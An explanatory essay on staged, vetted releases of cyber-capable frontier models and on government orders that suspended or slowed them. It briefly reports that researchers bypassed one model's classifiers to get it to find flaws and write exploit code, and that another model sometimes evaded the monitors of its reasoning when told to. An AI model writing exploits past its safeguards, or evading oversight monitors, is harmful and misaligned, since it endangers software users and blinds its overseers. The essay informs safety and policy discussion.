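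In response, Anthropic planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to repairing them, and began offering the partners' search tools to other trusted security teams on request. It also chose the second group partly to fill gaps in the first, adding power, water and healthcare organisations. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Giving more organisations access increases the risk that an outsider gets in. Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. If each organisation has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 63 per cent with 200.

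Anthropic instead required safeguards that were both strong and precise before public release. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model of this class, to the public anyway, accepting safeguards that were strong but imprecise. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic set Fable 5's *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

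The Glasswing partners could show Anthropic what such a model could do to software, but their work did little to test whether strangers could defeat Fable's classifiers. To test that, Anthropic relied on attacks by its own staff, private testers and the American and British governments. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they spent thousands of hours on these attacks and found no *universal jailbreak*, a method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

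On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the vetted users of Mythos 5. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

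Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and withdrawing Fable did little to improve security. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though it says the government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged the safeguards extremely strong.

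Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. It is hard to tell whether the classifier or these promises persuaded the government, because they came together and Anthropic describes no test that Fable had to pass.

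A percentage rollout would have been of limited help here. With a 1 per cent stage, fewer people would have lost Fable, but the stage would still have included foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says companies now need to consider whether they should be able to establish users' nationality.

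### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

While Fable was still unavailable, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), this was the first such advance request to an American AI company. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

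The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got the models through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed because this seemed the best route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent because that would keep the best tools from the public and from many of the defenders who need them.

OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. The preview was well suited to the second question, because trusted partners can report when the model blocks a harmless request. But they have little reason to attack the model, which made the preview a poor test of protection against misuse. For that, OpenAI used outside experts and an automated search for jailbreaks that took over 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip.

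The preview also left out ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI help page, so it could not reveal faults that arise from how people use the chatbot. Some of the first users were prominent commentators on AI. The personal newsletter by ndurner, *GPT 5.6 release*, names the business professor Ethan Mollick as one of them. Such people can describe a model's faults well, but they know much more about AI than most ChatGPT users.

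The public release came 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that access might take 24 hours to reach everyone. OpenAI therefore expanded access from a small group of partners to a very large public in about a day, without the intermediate stages that might have revealed ordinary faults.

It is unclear what the preview changed. Noqta, a less established source, reports that CAISI used the time to run further tests, including on cyber and biological safeguards, and met OpenAI's engineers. But OpenAI's preview announcement included no limit on misuse or false alarms that the models had to meet before wider release. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI expected to widen access after a couple of weeks if all went well. The public launch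 came roughly on that schedule, either because the preview went well or because OpenAI had largely settled the date beforehand.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI made its main safety changes to Astra before any customer had it. It found that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its safety rules, so it delayed parts of the model's development and release. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, the strengthened model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be acting without permission.

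On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that this early access was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. Yet OpenAI promised paying users the model "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days might be enough to repair one urgent flaw, but Glasswing's partners had found thousands that needed work.

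TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that even that much delay in the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that Altman apologized and promised broader access soon.

The more important limit was on Astra's abilities. The version for paying users refuses advanced cyber work, which OpenAI planned to offer first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. Neither group was likely to discover the main weakness that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on launch day, because finding it took deliberate testing. When researchers told Astra to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

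Google began more cautiously with Argon, giving it to security teams in its Fairwind programme and to its own staff. Fairwind vets organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that the security firm Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed personal data in hospital software, which Google says earlier models had missed. Google said it would use the first group's feedback to improve its safeguards. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

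In mid-October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to two paid plans. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google also planned to admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, whose version has no cyber guardrails. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still had to wait. Both say that Google's programmers had become more productive with Argon, but neither mentions a safeguard that Google changed because of the first group's feedback. Requiring a subscription is also weak vetting because an attacker can buy one, although doing so leaves a payment record.

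At Anthropic, giving selected organisations separate access began as a first stage of release and has become a lasting arrangement. By late November the company offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, and offered the public Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 75.3 per cent for Mythos and 74.6 per cent for Fable on a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards reduce performance very little on that test. They can restrict security and biology researchers more, and those researchers have to apply for the less restricted version.

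### Who chooses, and who can check?

Xataka (2026) criticises these releases, pointing out that outsiders can't audit a model they can't use. Google published Argon's test results itself, and few independent researchers could repeat the tests. Developers can answer that government institutes and hired experts test the models before release, as they did with Fable 5. But outsiders can judge such tests only if somebody publishes what the testers tried and found. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, how the government had tested Astra, he called it the "standard testing process" and declined to explain further.

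Early access can also give a company an advantage over its competitors. A bank in Project Glasswing can repair its systems before its rivals can, and its staff learn to use the next generation of models. Anthropic defends this by saying that the partners' software serves enormous numbers of people and that the partners share what they learn with the wider industry. This defence is persuasive for the maintainers of widely used free software, but less so for a bank's private systems. It is weaker still for general previews. Argon's early testers included the consultancy Deloitte and the legal publisher LexisNexis, neither of which has defending critical software as its main business.

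Restricting access also benefits developers, Xataka argues, by protecting their lead over competitors who try to copy their models. Altman had dismissed the restrictions on Mythos as "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon limited its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders", as Machine Herald recounts. The reversal suggests that OpenAI came to see a real security reason for such limits, though a company with that reason can also benefit from the publicity.

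Xataka also objects that nobody outside can audit the criteria for choosing users. Anthropic has explained its priorities in general terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But a rejected organisation can't tell from this why another got in. Publishing every detail of the vetting could help attackers pass it, but companies could publish how many organisations applied, how many they rejected and on what general grounds, and let rejected applicants appeal.

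### What governments require

An American executive order of 2 June 2026 asks some AI companies to submit new models for government review before release. The review is voluntary, but ten days later the government showed that it could also use compulsion when it imposed export controls on Fable. OpenAI received its request while those controls were in force, which must have made the request harder to refuse. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law with clear and public rules for doing so.

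The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A company might limit access to vetted users at first, widen it gradually based on monitoring after release, or hold back the weights. The Code doesn't require staged access, and it sets no group size or minimum period.

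The Code connects wider access to what the company learns from monitoring. Glasswing's expansion fits this fairly well, since Anthropic used the first partners' experience to decide whom to add and what help to offer. Astra's first stage fits it badly, because OpenAI promised the next stage before the first group had used the model.
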